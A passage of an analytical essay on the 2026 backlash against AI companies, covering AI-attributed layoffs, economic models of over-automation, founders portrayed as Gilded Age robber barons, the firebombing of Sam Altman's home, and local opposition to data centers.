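The most often quoted numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers named AI in 142,393 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Employers had named AI in 214,218 cuts since 2023.

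These numbers are small compared with normal labor market turnover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. More people claimed benefits in that one exceptionally good week than lost jobs to AI in eleven months, by employers' own account. In Challenger's own summary, Blumenfeld (2026) reported that total announced cuts had fallen by 41 percent from 2025, partly because government cuts fell by 92 percent.

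The monthly counts are erratic. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce such a jump. November's included a plan by Procter & Gamble to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, for which it named AI as one reason among several. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. So much of the November count is probably jobs that people still hold and may keep for years.

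### AI-washing

A company that would have cut jobs anyway has good reasons to attribute the cuts to AI. Investors will probably take weak sales or excessive hiring as bad news, but may welcome a claim that software lets the company do the same work with fewer people. Citing AI also spares managers from admitting a mistake, and the public may be slightly more forgiving, as Ladreit's experiment with robots suggested.

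Some employers may prefer not to cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Fortune reported that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but that the company described the cuts as a way to reduce bureaucracy. If AI contributed to those cuts, a count based on employers' stated reasons would miss its role, so such counts can understate AI job losses as well as overstate them.

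Nobody outside a company can observe what it would have done without AI, so economists look for indirect signs. If the announcements were accurate and the numbers large, occupations exposed to AI should be shrinking, and workers in them should be losing jobs more often than before. The Yale and ADP data show neither. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, said that claims of AI replacing workers en masse do not match the data. The article adds that a company's plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting if it does not specify the work AI will change. Such signs can suggest that employers exaggerate AI's role, but they cannot prove that a particular employer did.

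Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary and that most companies would conclude the same within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). But Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later, and even after the cuts it was larger than before the pandemic. Dorsey may still have been right about AI, but Block had hired so quickly that it had an obvious reason to shrink anyway.

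When an employer uses AI as an excuse for layoffs, some of the anger will fall on the companies that build it. This is closer to scapegoating than most of the wider dispute, because the employer benefits when people blame AI companies and overlook its own decision. AI companies cannot easily object, because denying that their software caused the layoffs would undermine their sales pitch.

### Whether new work will replace the old

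In May 2026 David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay calling the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*). He accuses the pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people.

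The belief is mistaken because cheaper work creates demand. Suppose a bookkeeper spends ten hours a year on each of 100 clients, and software reduces this to four. If she keeps the same clients, 600 of her 1,000 hours of work disappear. If lower prices raise her number of clients to 300, her work grows to 1,200 hours. Even if she gains no clients, her existing ones will spend the money they save on something else, which somebody has to produce. The number of bookkeeping jobs may therefore fall without reducing the total number of jobs in the economy.

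Historical precedent supports George's argument. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, while farm output nearly tripled and workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. By George's figures, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, but the country gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. He also cites a recent working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over three years. Another recent study he cites, from the Census Bureau, found modest changes, divided almost equally between increases and decreases.

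These examples show that new work has appeared in the past, but not that it went to the people who lost the old work. An analyst's job in New York is little help to a 55-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio who lacks the degree to apply for it. The move from farms took decades, and many of the people who benefited were the farmhands' children. The economy can pass George's test even if millions of people earn less for the rest of their working lives.

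A more fundamental reply is that although people will always want more goods and services, humans may not be the ones who provide them. Tractors could not do the office work that replaced farm work, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of both the old work and the new. The economist Anton Korinek told the New York Times that if the attempt to build human-level AI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." This argument avoids the fallacy because it does not depend on there being a fixed amount of work.

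Andreessen Horowitz has a financial reason to play down job losses, because it has invested billions in AI and fear of job losses invites regulation. But the historical examples are real, and so far the employment figures mostly support George. He also calls the forecasts "unhelpful marketing", which is close to Krugman's view that the industry itself frightened the public.

### The AI Layoff Trap

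George assumes that the money saved by automation comes back as demand for other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask what happens if much of it does not. Their model describes an industry of identical firms that compete with one another. Each firm chooses what share of its workers to replace with AI, knowing exactly what the consequences will be. The model has four main quantities:

- *s* is what a firm saves by replacing one worker, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
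- *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses when a worker is replaced. It depends on how much of workers' income goes to the industry's products and how much of the lost wage new jobs or benefits make up.
- *k* measures how quickly AI becomes harder to install as firms automate more difficult tasks.
- *N* is the number of firms.

A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. But the lost spending is spread across all the firms, so it bears only *ℓ/N*. The best share to replace is then:

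- For each firm on its own: (s − ℓ/N) / k
- For all the firms together: (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose workers earn $100 a day and AI does the same work for $30, so *s* is $70. New jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of a displaced worker's wage, which leaves her $70 a day poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so *ℓ* is $35. The paper uses these proportions as an illustration. Suppose also that the cost of installing the AI rises steadily from nothing for the first worker to $100 for the last, so *k* is 100.

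Once the firms have replaced 35 percent of their workers, replacing another saves $70, but installing the replacement costs $35 and the industry loses $35 of sales, so the industry gains nothing by going further. But if there are ten firms, the one replacing the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales and still gains $31.50. Every firm has the same incentive, so they continue until they have replaced 66.5 percent.

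| Situation | Workers replaced | Gain in profit per original worker, per day | Workers' average daily income ($100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms act as one | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | $1.16 | $53.45 |

In the model, competition leaves both workers and owners worse off than they would be if firms automated less. Firms that know this still automate too much, because each does better by automating more, whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement would collapse for the same reason. In an extended version of the model, better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others and none succeeds.

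Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully solve the problem. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be $31.50 a day per replaced worker, equal to the sales that other firms lose. A basic income would help displaced workers, but neither it nor a tax on capital income would change a firm's incentive to automate. Retraining and giving workers shares in their companies would narrow but not close the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them.

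The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the basic model, wages are fixed, firms produce no more with AI than without it, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The paper relaxes each assumption and reports that the problem persists once automation is profitable enough. But it measures workers' income in money. The industry sells the same quantity of goods at lower prices, so displaced workers' living standards would fall by less than their income. In a real economy, a central bank could also cut interest rates to support spending.

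The most important assumption is about how much of their lost wages displaced workers recover. If they quickly find equally good jobs, *ℓ* is zero and the trap disappears. George expects roughly this to happen eventually. The model does not predict how quickly workers will find new jobs, so it cannot show that he is wrong. As evidence that firms are already in the trap, the paper cites layoffs that employers, including Block, attribute to AI. Such attributions are the least reliable kind of evidence available.

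If the model is right, much of the blame now aimed at AI companies is misplaced. The model includes these companies only through the price of their product. In the model, employers automate too much because competition rewards it, and only a government could impose the tax that would stop them.

### Present and expected losses

AI improved faster in 2026 than the employment data can show. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Lichtenberg still gave that figure for March 2026, and cited economists and computer scientists who expected AI's weaknesses to slow its spread for decades. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had succeeded on 41.3 percent.

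A rise of that size can change employers' behavior abruptly. Suppose a company buys 100 projects from freelancers at $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. It could instead try AI first, at $20 a project plus $100 to check each result, and send the failures to freelancers. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, this would cost about $109,500, more than using freelancers alone. With a success rate of 41 percent, it would cost about $71,000, and freelancers would lose 41 projects. The company saves money only when the success rate is above 12 percent, so AI could improve for years without displacing anyone and then displace many people within months.

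Low displacement so far is therefore weak evidence about the next few years. The ADP data end in June 2026 and the wage study's data end in 2025, so neither covers a period when employers could use agents as capable as those available in November.

Still, a 41 percent success rate on freelance projects does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of jobs, because freelance projects have clear instructions and a finished product, while most jobs also involve meetings, unclear requests and responsibility for mistakes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but not the jobs themselves.

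Employers may also be slow to act on what AI can do. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025. They told randomly chosen participants how much of tax firms' work experts thought computers could already do, including all of the core tasks of a tax clerk. Most had underestimated this share. The information did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, or the number of vacancies they advertised. They did expect higher revenue and profits but hardly any higher wages, so if they were right, AI could enrich the owners of these firms without job losses.

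Employers' expectations about AI can also reduce hiring before the technology is ready. A beginner usually costs more to train than she produces in her first year, so an employer who expects an AI agent to do her work by 2028 has less reason to hire her in 2026. Some of the decline in young people's employment could therefore have come from what employers had heard about future AI, much of it from the companies selling it.

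## How founders came to be portrayed as villains

Technology founders were once among the most admired people in the United States. In his January 2011 State of the Union address, Barack Obama called the country the nation "of Edison and the Wright brothers" and "of Google and Facebook". A month earlier, *Time* had named Mark Zuckerberg its person of the year. *The new robber barons aren't ready for the fight* (Dash, 2026) recalls that politicians of every kind were happy to pose with founders, and that news stories assumed parents hoped to raise "the next Zuckerberg".

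The admiration was never universal. The film *The Social Network* (2010) portrayed Zuckerberg as a brilliant student who betrays his best friend, and Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013) is about a cheerful internet company that abolishes privacy. Wages and inequality hardly come up in either. Later films were harsher. The technology billionaire in *Glass Onion* (2022) is a fraud and a murderer. In *Mountainhead* (2025), a founder releases AI tools that make convincing fake videos, and violence spreads around the world. He refuses to withdraw them and discusses taking over governments with his rich friends.

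Politicians' language changed too. At a hearing in July 2020, the Democratic congressman David Cicilline said Americans should not "bow before the emperors of the online economy". In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, Joe Biden warned that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". Five days later, technology billionaires attended Trump's inauguration. Their companies accounted for roughly a fifth of the value of all American public companies, according to the historian Joshua Zeitz, whom Fea (2025) quotes in *A new Gilded Age?*.

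These examples illustrate the change but cannot measure it. Films have always had rich villains, and Superman's enemy Lex Luthor had been a corrupt businessman since 1986. Better evidence would come from counting how often a fixed set of newspapers called founders "oligarchs" each year, and how often they used the word for bankers or oil executives. But the hostile portrait is older than the AI boom. In March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT was released, Dash warned that people would turn on technology's leaders as they had once turned on oil and steel barons.

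### Four accusations

Dash was accusing founders of being monopolists. Robert Reich made the same accusation in the Guardian in November 2018, when he compared Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Google's founders to the industrialists of the late nineteenth century and called for the government to break up their companies. Dash's essay of November 2026 adds that founders have gone to war with their own employees. By his count, close to a million technology workers have lost their jobs. The Republican senator Josh Hawley made a similar comparison to Reich's in his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). Hawley also wanted to break up the companies, but he was more concerned than Reich with their power to silence conservatives.

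A second accusation is that founders buy political power. Whether a founder faces it seems to depend partly on which party he is helping. Krugman argues in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* that JD Vance would not be vice president without the investor Peter Thiel's money, and that Elon Musk used his position in the government in 2025 to gut foreign aid. Conservatives had earlier accused Zuckerberg of the same kind of influence. He and his wife gave roughly $400 million to support election offices in 2020, and Mollie Hemingway's book *Rigged* (2021) presented the grants as part of a scheme to defeat Trump. By 2025 Zuckerberg was a guest at Trump's inauguration, and more of the criticism came from the left.

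Founders' political influence is also easy to exaggerate. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, credits technology billionaires with securing more fossil fuel production, corporate tax cuts, subsidies for data centers and the gutting of programs against inequality. They probably did have much to do with the subsidies. But oil companies wanted more drilling, nearly every large corporation wanted lower taxes, and Hart-Landsberg concedes that Trump largely shared the billionaires' agenda anyway. Holding a few founders mostly responsible for all of these policies understates the role of other lobbies.

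Some critics accuse founders of knowingly building something dangerous. Of the four accusations, this one has the least to do with inequality. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, describes industry leaders who talk of "building god", some of whom believe that humanity's destiny is to create artificial successors. On the right, Joe Allen, a contributor to Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, attacked similar beliefs in the book *Dark Aeon* (2023). Much of the evidence critics use comes from founders' own statements. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 Altman and Dario Amodei signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

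The last accusation is that founders profit from other people's lost work. Diehl describes companies that copied the work of writers and artists without permission and then offered to automate their jobs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites studies in which executives are more excited about AI than their employees are, and asks whether the executives would be as excited if they didn't expect AI to cut labor costs. The implication is reasonable, but most of those executives run companies that buy AI rather than build it. According to The Atlantic, politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Bannon accuse AI companies of putting profits before American workers.

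### How well the Gilded Age comparison fits

The Gilded Age lasted from the end of the Civil War to about 1900 and is named after an 1873 satirical novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner. Critics called the era's richest industrialists "robber barons," including Andrew Carnegie in steel and John D. Rockefeller in oil. Fortune (2026) compares AI's role today to steel's role then.

Writers have been declaring a second Gilded Age for almost forty years. They applied the phrase to the junk-bond traders of the 1980s and the top 1 percent in the 2010s, well before they applied it to AI companies. This supports Merchant and Sun's view that AI founders are the latest target of an old resentment. But the largest fortunes have also shifted from finance and retail toward technology, which partly explains why critics shifted their attention too.

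The comparison with the Gilded Age fits best on wealth, although the data are limited. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 0.1 percent of Americans hold over 14 percent of the nation's wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve data that begin in 1989. A 2014 study by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman put the share at about 22 percent, close to the peaks of 1916 and 1929. The two estimates use different methods and differ so much that it is hard to say whether wealth is as concentrated as it was a century ago. Saez and Zucman's series also doesn't cover the Gilded Age, which ended before the series begins in 1913.

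Individual fortunes are easier to compare. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review calculates that Rockefeller's wealth peaked in 1913 at about 2.3 percent of American GDP, and that $1 trillion would be about 3.2 percent today. On those figures, a modern founder would need about $720 billion to match Rockefeller. Musk, who came close to being a trillionaire after SpaceX went public in 2026, has passed him. No other founder is close. Bezos's fortune, roughly $200 billion according to the article, is about 0.6 percent of GDP.

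The charge of monopoly fits some technology companies better than others. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil at its height. Google's position in online search is similar, and a judge has found it illegal. *The Robber Barons Are Back. Here’s What We Should Do About It* (Hoffman, 2026) cites that case as a model for dealing with the rest. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI compete fiercely to sell AI models, and Chinese companies give capable ones away. If AI destroys jobs, the cause may be too much competition among the companies selling and adopting it, as the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggests. In that case, breaking up the sellers would not help.

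The biggest difference between the first Gilded Age and today is labor relations. In 1892 a wage dispute at Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, led to a gun battle between strikers and hired guards that killed at least ten people. Carnegie's enemies included his own employees, who could stop production. Most people who fear AI have never worked for an AI company, so they cannot strike against one. The historian Richard White notes in *Comparing the First and Second Gilded Ages* (Cambridge University Press) that organized labor was militant and often successful in the first period and is now in decline. Americans were also far poorer in the 1880s than in the 1980s, when inequality began to rise again.

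The politics of the two eras also differ. White places the earlier movement against monopoly on the left, and thinks the most powerful movement of the present era has come from the right. Patheos' *Back to the Gilded Age* cites the conservative writer Matthew Continetti's point that the populist William Jennings Bryan kept losing presidential elections, while Trump, also a populist, won. Technology billionaires then allied themselves with Trump, which Carnegie and Rockefeller never had to do with Bryan. White does see a similarity in how government behaved. He argues that the Gilded Age was never a free market and could as easily be called a golden age of subsidies, tariffs and court rulings that favored the rich.

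Critics often say that the robber barons at least gave something back. Carnegie paid for 1,689 public libraries in the United States, and Rockefeller founded the University of Chicago. Krugman cites Forbes' finding that Musk and Thiel have given away almost none of their wealth, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review criticizes today's billionaires for giving to old institutions instead of building new ones. Musk and Thiel have little to do with Anthropic, whose staff have promised billions of dollars to nonprofits. Carnegie's workers hated him even though he had begun building libraries nine years before the Homestead strike.

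### What founders said about jobs

In 2021, Altman came close to announcing that his product would put much of the middle class out of work, which none of the robber barons had done. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he predicted that AI would be able to do almost any job within decades, that power would shift from labor to capital, and that without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed taxing land and large companies at 2.5 percent of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen.

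Amodei's forecast was much more immediate. In 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent within one to five years. At 20 percent, about 33 million people in a labor force of about 167 million would be unemployed, compared with fewer than 7 million in November 2026. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs seems unlikely to raise unemployment that far by itself. Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI hold only about 4 percent of the jobs in ADP's payroll data. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers found other work, unemployment would rise by about two points. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but AI would still have to displace many experienced workers to bring unemployment near 20 percent. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 has not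 proved him wrong.

Munis reports that Vinod Khosla predicted AI would be capable of doing 80 percent of jobs by 2030, leaving them open to displacement. This forecast was less drastic than the headlines about it, because employers would still have to decide to replace people, and the experience of German tax firms suggests that they can be slow to do so. But Khosla also predicted "massive job dislocation", and he answered "Maybe, maybe not" when he asked himself whether new kinds of jobs would appear.

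Younger people in the industry talk about a "permanent underclass". According to Sun, "underclass" came into use in the 1960s to describe factory workers left behind by automation. In the new version, people have a few years to get rich before machines can do all human work, after which everyone stays in the class they are in. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old startup founder, described this year as people's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen. Amodei also used the word in January 2026, when he warned of an unemployed or very poorly paid underclass of people with "lower intellectual ability", a phrase very likely to offend the people it describes.

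### The retreat and the offers

Shortly after Arizona graduates booed Eric Schmidt in May 2026, Krugman observed that Amodei and Altman had been trying to walk back their predictions of a jobs apocalypse. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, rebuked the rest of the industry in the Wall Street Journal. "You can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone", he said, add that AI might be a weapon, and then expect to use all the power for data centers. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors and builds data centers itself, so Nadella was also defending his own plans.

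Zuckerberg went further in August with a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI. He was surprised that so many AI developers were "so filled with doom", and promised that everyone could share in the abundance to come. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that executives are treating a dispute over who benefits as a problem of trust that better messages can solve. People who heard in 2025 that half of entry-level jobs might vanish, and in 2026 that they need not worry, have little reason to believe either statement. The industry also had not fully softened its message. In September, Anthropic published scenarios for 2030 that included one with 12 percent unemployment.

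Companies also began to offer people a share of the gains. In a policy paper of April 2026, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour working week, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which legislation OpenAI supported, a spokesperson named none, though the company said it had discussed the fund with members of Congress and the Trump administration. The year before, however, OpenAI had removed a rule that limited its early investors to 100 times their money, under which anything beyond that would have gone to its nonprofit parent.

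Anthropic had not yet published a set of economic policies when Sun wrote. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told her that society could choose to create far more jobs in teaching and nursing and pay them far better, and that AI companies would have to "deliver on the money side". When asked whether his institute would lobby for such measures, he demurred. Google had endorsed fifteen bills, but these dealt with education and measuring AI's effects on workers, and would redistribute very little. The companies' offers to share wealth show that they accept their critics' premise that AI may make a few people very rich at the expense of many others. The offers are weak evidence of generosity, because they cost a company nothing until a legislature acts on them.

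### Whether the warnings were marketing or candor

Investors' behavior gives some support to Krugman's view that the warnings were a sales strategy. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* that Block's share price rose by as much as 25 percent when the company cut nearly half its staff and credited AI. Anthropic sells software agents to businesses, and its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first months of 2026. A chief executive who says that these agents can replace junior staff is also telling potential customers what the product does.

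But the marketing account does not explain the timing well. Altman published his warning about labor and capital more than a year and a half before ChatGPT existed, and included a proposal to tax companies like his own. OpenAI's message also became more optimistic before the backlash. Sun reports that when the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined in April 2024, he emphasized new jobs and economic growth, and that his team appeared to give low priority to research that might produce unflattering results, including long-run economic forecasts. Lehane says he wanted practical work that would inform policy. If frightening people about jobs had been entirely good for business, OpenAI would have had no reason to hire someone to present a more optimistic view.

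Differences between audiences may explain some of this. Alarm can attract investors and corporate customers while repelling voters and legislators, and a company needs all four. The evidence, including the private pessimism Sun found in the industry, suggests that many executives believed their warnings, and that commercial interest affected when and how loudly they gave them. A better test would compare what the same executives told investors, employees and Congress in the same months.

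Being candid does little for the founders' reputation, because they are admitting that they expect their product to ruin many people's careers. Amodei could answer that other companies would build it anyway, and that the public is better off with a warning. These are fair reasons to warn people, but weaker reasons to build the product.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) lists charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and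 possessing an unregistered firearm. In May, he pleaded not guilty in a California court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday reported.

Prosecutors say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning" that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. According to Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, it discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". The prosecutors' published summary does not mention jobs or inequality. On Instagram he had called himself a "butlerian jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

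His lawyer, however, said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and that he acted in "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (SFist, 2026). The court heard on July 8 that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense was not pursuing that option at the time. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Police were also trying to identify a young woman they considered a possible accomplice, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

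Psychosis and fear of extinction could both have played a part, and a written justification does not show what made a person act. It is even harder to say whether anyone else's words influenced the suspect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Other commentators blamed protesters, journalists or Altman's own apocalyptic language. The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman a few days before the attack. But PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said that the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier, so his interest in the subject long predated the article. He posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged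 one as ambiguous.

Karpf, a critic of the industry, accuses Altman of using the attacker to discredit everyone who raises concerns about AI. He thinks an industry this large was bound to face opposition whatever its critics said. But in his own statement, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric and tactics. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over shots fired near Altman's home. It was unclear whether they were aiming at it, and authorities released both within days without charging them.

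Many people online applauded the attack. Roytburg quotes comments from Instagram and TikTok such as "He's not scared enough" and "Finally some good news on my feed". *AI populism's warning shots* noted that most of the AI safety community, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack. The blogger Zvi, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the Instagram comments were the most frightening reaction, because they came from the general public and had nothing to do with that risk. The applause and the attack may therefore have had different causes. *The Pitchforks Are Digital* (2026), published by the conservative site PJ Media, likened the applause to the online response to the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. If the comparison is right, some of the people cheering would have cheered an attack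 on almost any powerful executive.

Comments are poor evidence of how common this feeling is. People who are horrified by an attack mostly don't comment on a video about it, and sites tend to promote whatever provokes a reaction. If a million people watched a clip and 2,000 left approving comments, the comments would look unanimous but come from only 0.2% of viewers. The comments do show that some people felt free to approve of attempted murder in public, which must worry anyone who runs an AI company.

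### The case for the founders

Defenders of founders argue that the public receives nearly all of the value founders create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American inventors and their investors had kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations since 1948 as extra profit, and that most of the rest had reached consumers through lower prices. Much of what technology companies provide is also free. In an experiment published in 2019 by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

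These figures are good evidence against the claim that founders only take, but they are less useful in a dispute about inequality. Nordhaus's estimate is an average for a period that ended in 2001, before most of today's technology fortunes existed. A benefit to consumers in general also does not compensate a translator who has lost her career. The second figure measures how much people value search, not how much worse search would be if someone other than Google's founders had built it.

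Defenders of technology founders can point to the benefits of their work, as defenders of the robber barons could. Prospect says the Gilded Age industrialists were both heroes and villains to their contemporaries, and credits them with creating prodigious wealth for the country. Khosla thinks AI could give everyone on the planet a free doctor within two or three years. Even Diehl, who believes the industry has earned its bad name, thinks it is an overcorrection to say that AI has no uses, since programmers and office workers plainly find it useful.

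Defenders also object to blaming a few men for an economic change. If Altman and Amodei resigned tomorrow, their companies would keep selling the same products, and competitors would take any customers they lost. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, made the strongest version of this argument, writing that the only choice is whether to hasten the revolution or "wait for others to initiate it". On this view, hatred of founders diverts attention from taxes, training and unemployment insurance, and exposes individuals to violence for something no individual controls.

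There is a good deal of truth in this. If someone else would have built the same technology at about the same time, founders deserve less of the blame for its effects, but they also deserve less of the credit and arguably less of the money. An executive can't defend a fortune as the reward for exceptional vision and also claim to have been interchangeable. Founders also make choices that competitors don't force on them, such as which politicians to support.

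Stories about villains do not always distract people from larger causes. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil (1904) was harsh about Rockefeller personally, and it helped build support for the antitrust case that broke up the company in 1911. The breakup changed the oil industry but did little about inequality. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and by 1913 was richer than ever.

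## Votes, data center disputes and strikes

During 2026, Americans acted on their hostility to AI mainly by opposing data centers. People who resent AI companies have few other ways to act. Most cannot strike against them, and losing one chatbot user barely affects a company. A data center is easier to oppose because its developer needs land, permits, a grid connection and often a tax break, and in much of the United States a town council or county board decides at least one of these. Residents can pack its meetings, collect signatures against its decisions and vote out its members.

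### Why people oppose data centers

A data center benefits users far away, but its neighbors live with the noise and the demand for water and power. Water came up in more than 40 percent of disputes, followed by energy use and electricity prices, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Opponents also complain that data centers create few jobs, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). By Krugman's figures, an $8.2 billion campus employs at most 150 people once it is running, so a developer can offer a town construction work and property tax revenue, but not as many permanent jobs as a car factory would.

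The effect on electricity bills is uncertain. Fortune (2026) cited studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's $150 monthly bill, that would add between $4.50 and about $22 a month. Many families would barely notice an extra $4.50, but $22 would be a burden for a poor family.

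Some opponents connect data centers directly to inequality. A Texas sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organizer who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". This complaint is aimed at politicians as much as at technology companies, so the larger cause does not escape blame.

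A majority of Americans told the research firm Heatmap Pro that they would strongly oppose a data center near their home, whereas nine months earlier the public had been about evenly divided, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. Gallup found 70 percent opposed. People also tend to object to landfills, prisons and apartment blocks near their homes, so these polls do not measure dislike of AI. But that reluctance would not explain such a change in nine months.

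### Blocked and canceled projects

Local opposition led developers to cancel six data center projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs that sells reports on the political risks of building data centers, also counts delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter, compared with 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025.

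The record did not last. In the second quarter the figure was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. The largest totals also exaggerate what opponents achieved, because they include delays. If a town delays a $10 billion project for six months and the developer then builds it, the total still includes the full $10 billion.

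Opponents have stopped only a small part of the construction. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, less than 5 percent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035. Some developers have probably found another town. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. The largest technology companies were on course to invest more than $690 billion in 2026. That figure covers one year's spending on everything they build, whereas a project's value may cover many years.

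The organizing is harder to dismiss. Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. It also counted more than 235,000 petition signatures during those three months. In the 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues, few of the people who said they would sign a petition on AI did. People seem much more willing to act against a particular data center than on AI in general.

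In response, Maine came within one House vote of banning data centers statewide. By September some governments were restricting data centers before anyone had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). That month the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers.

### The November ballot measures

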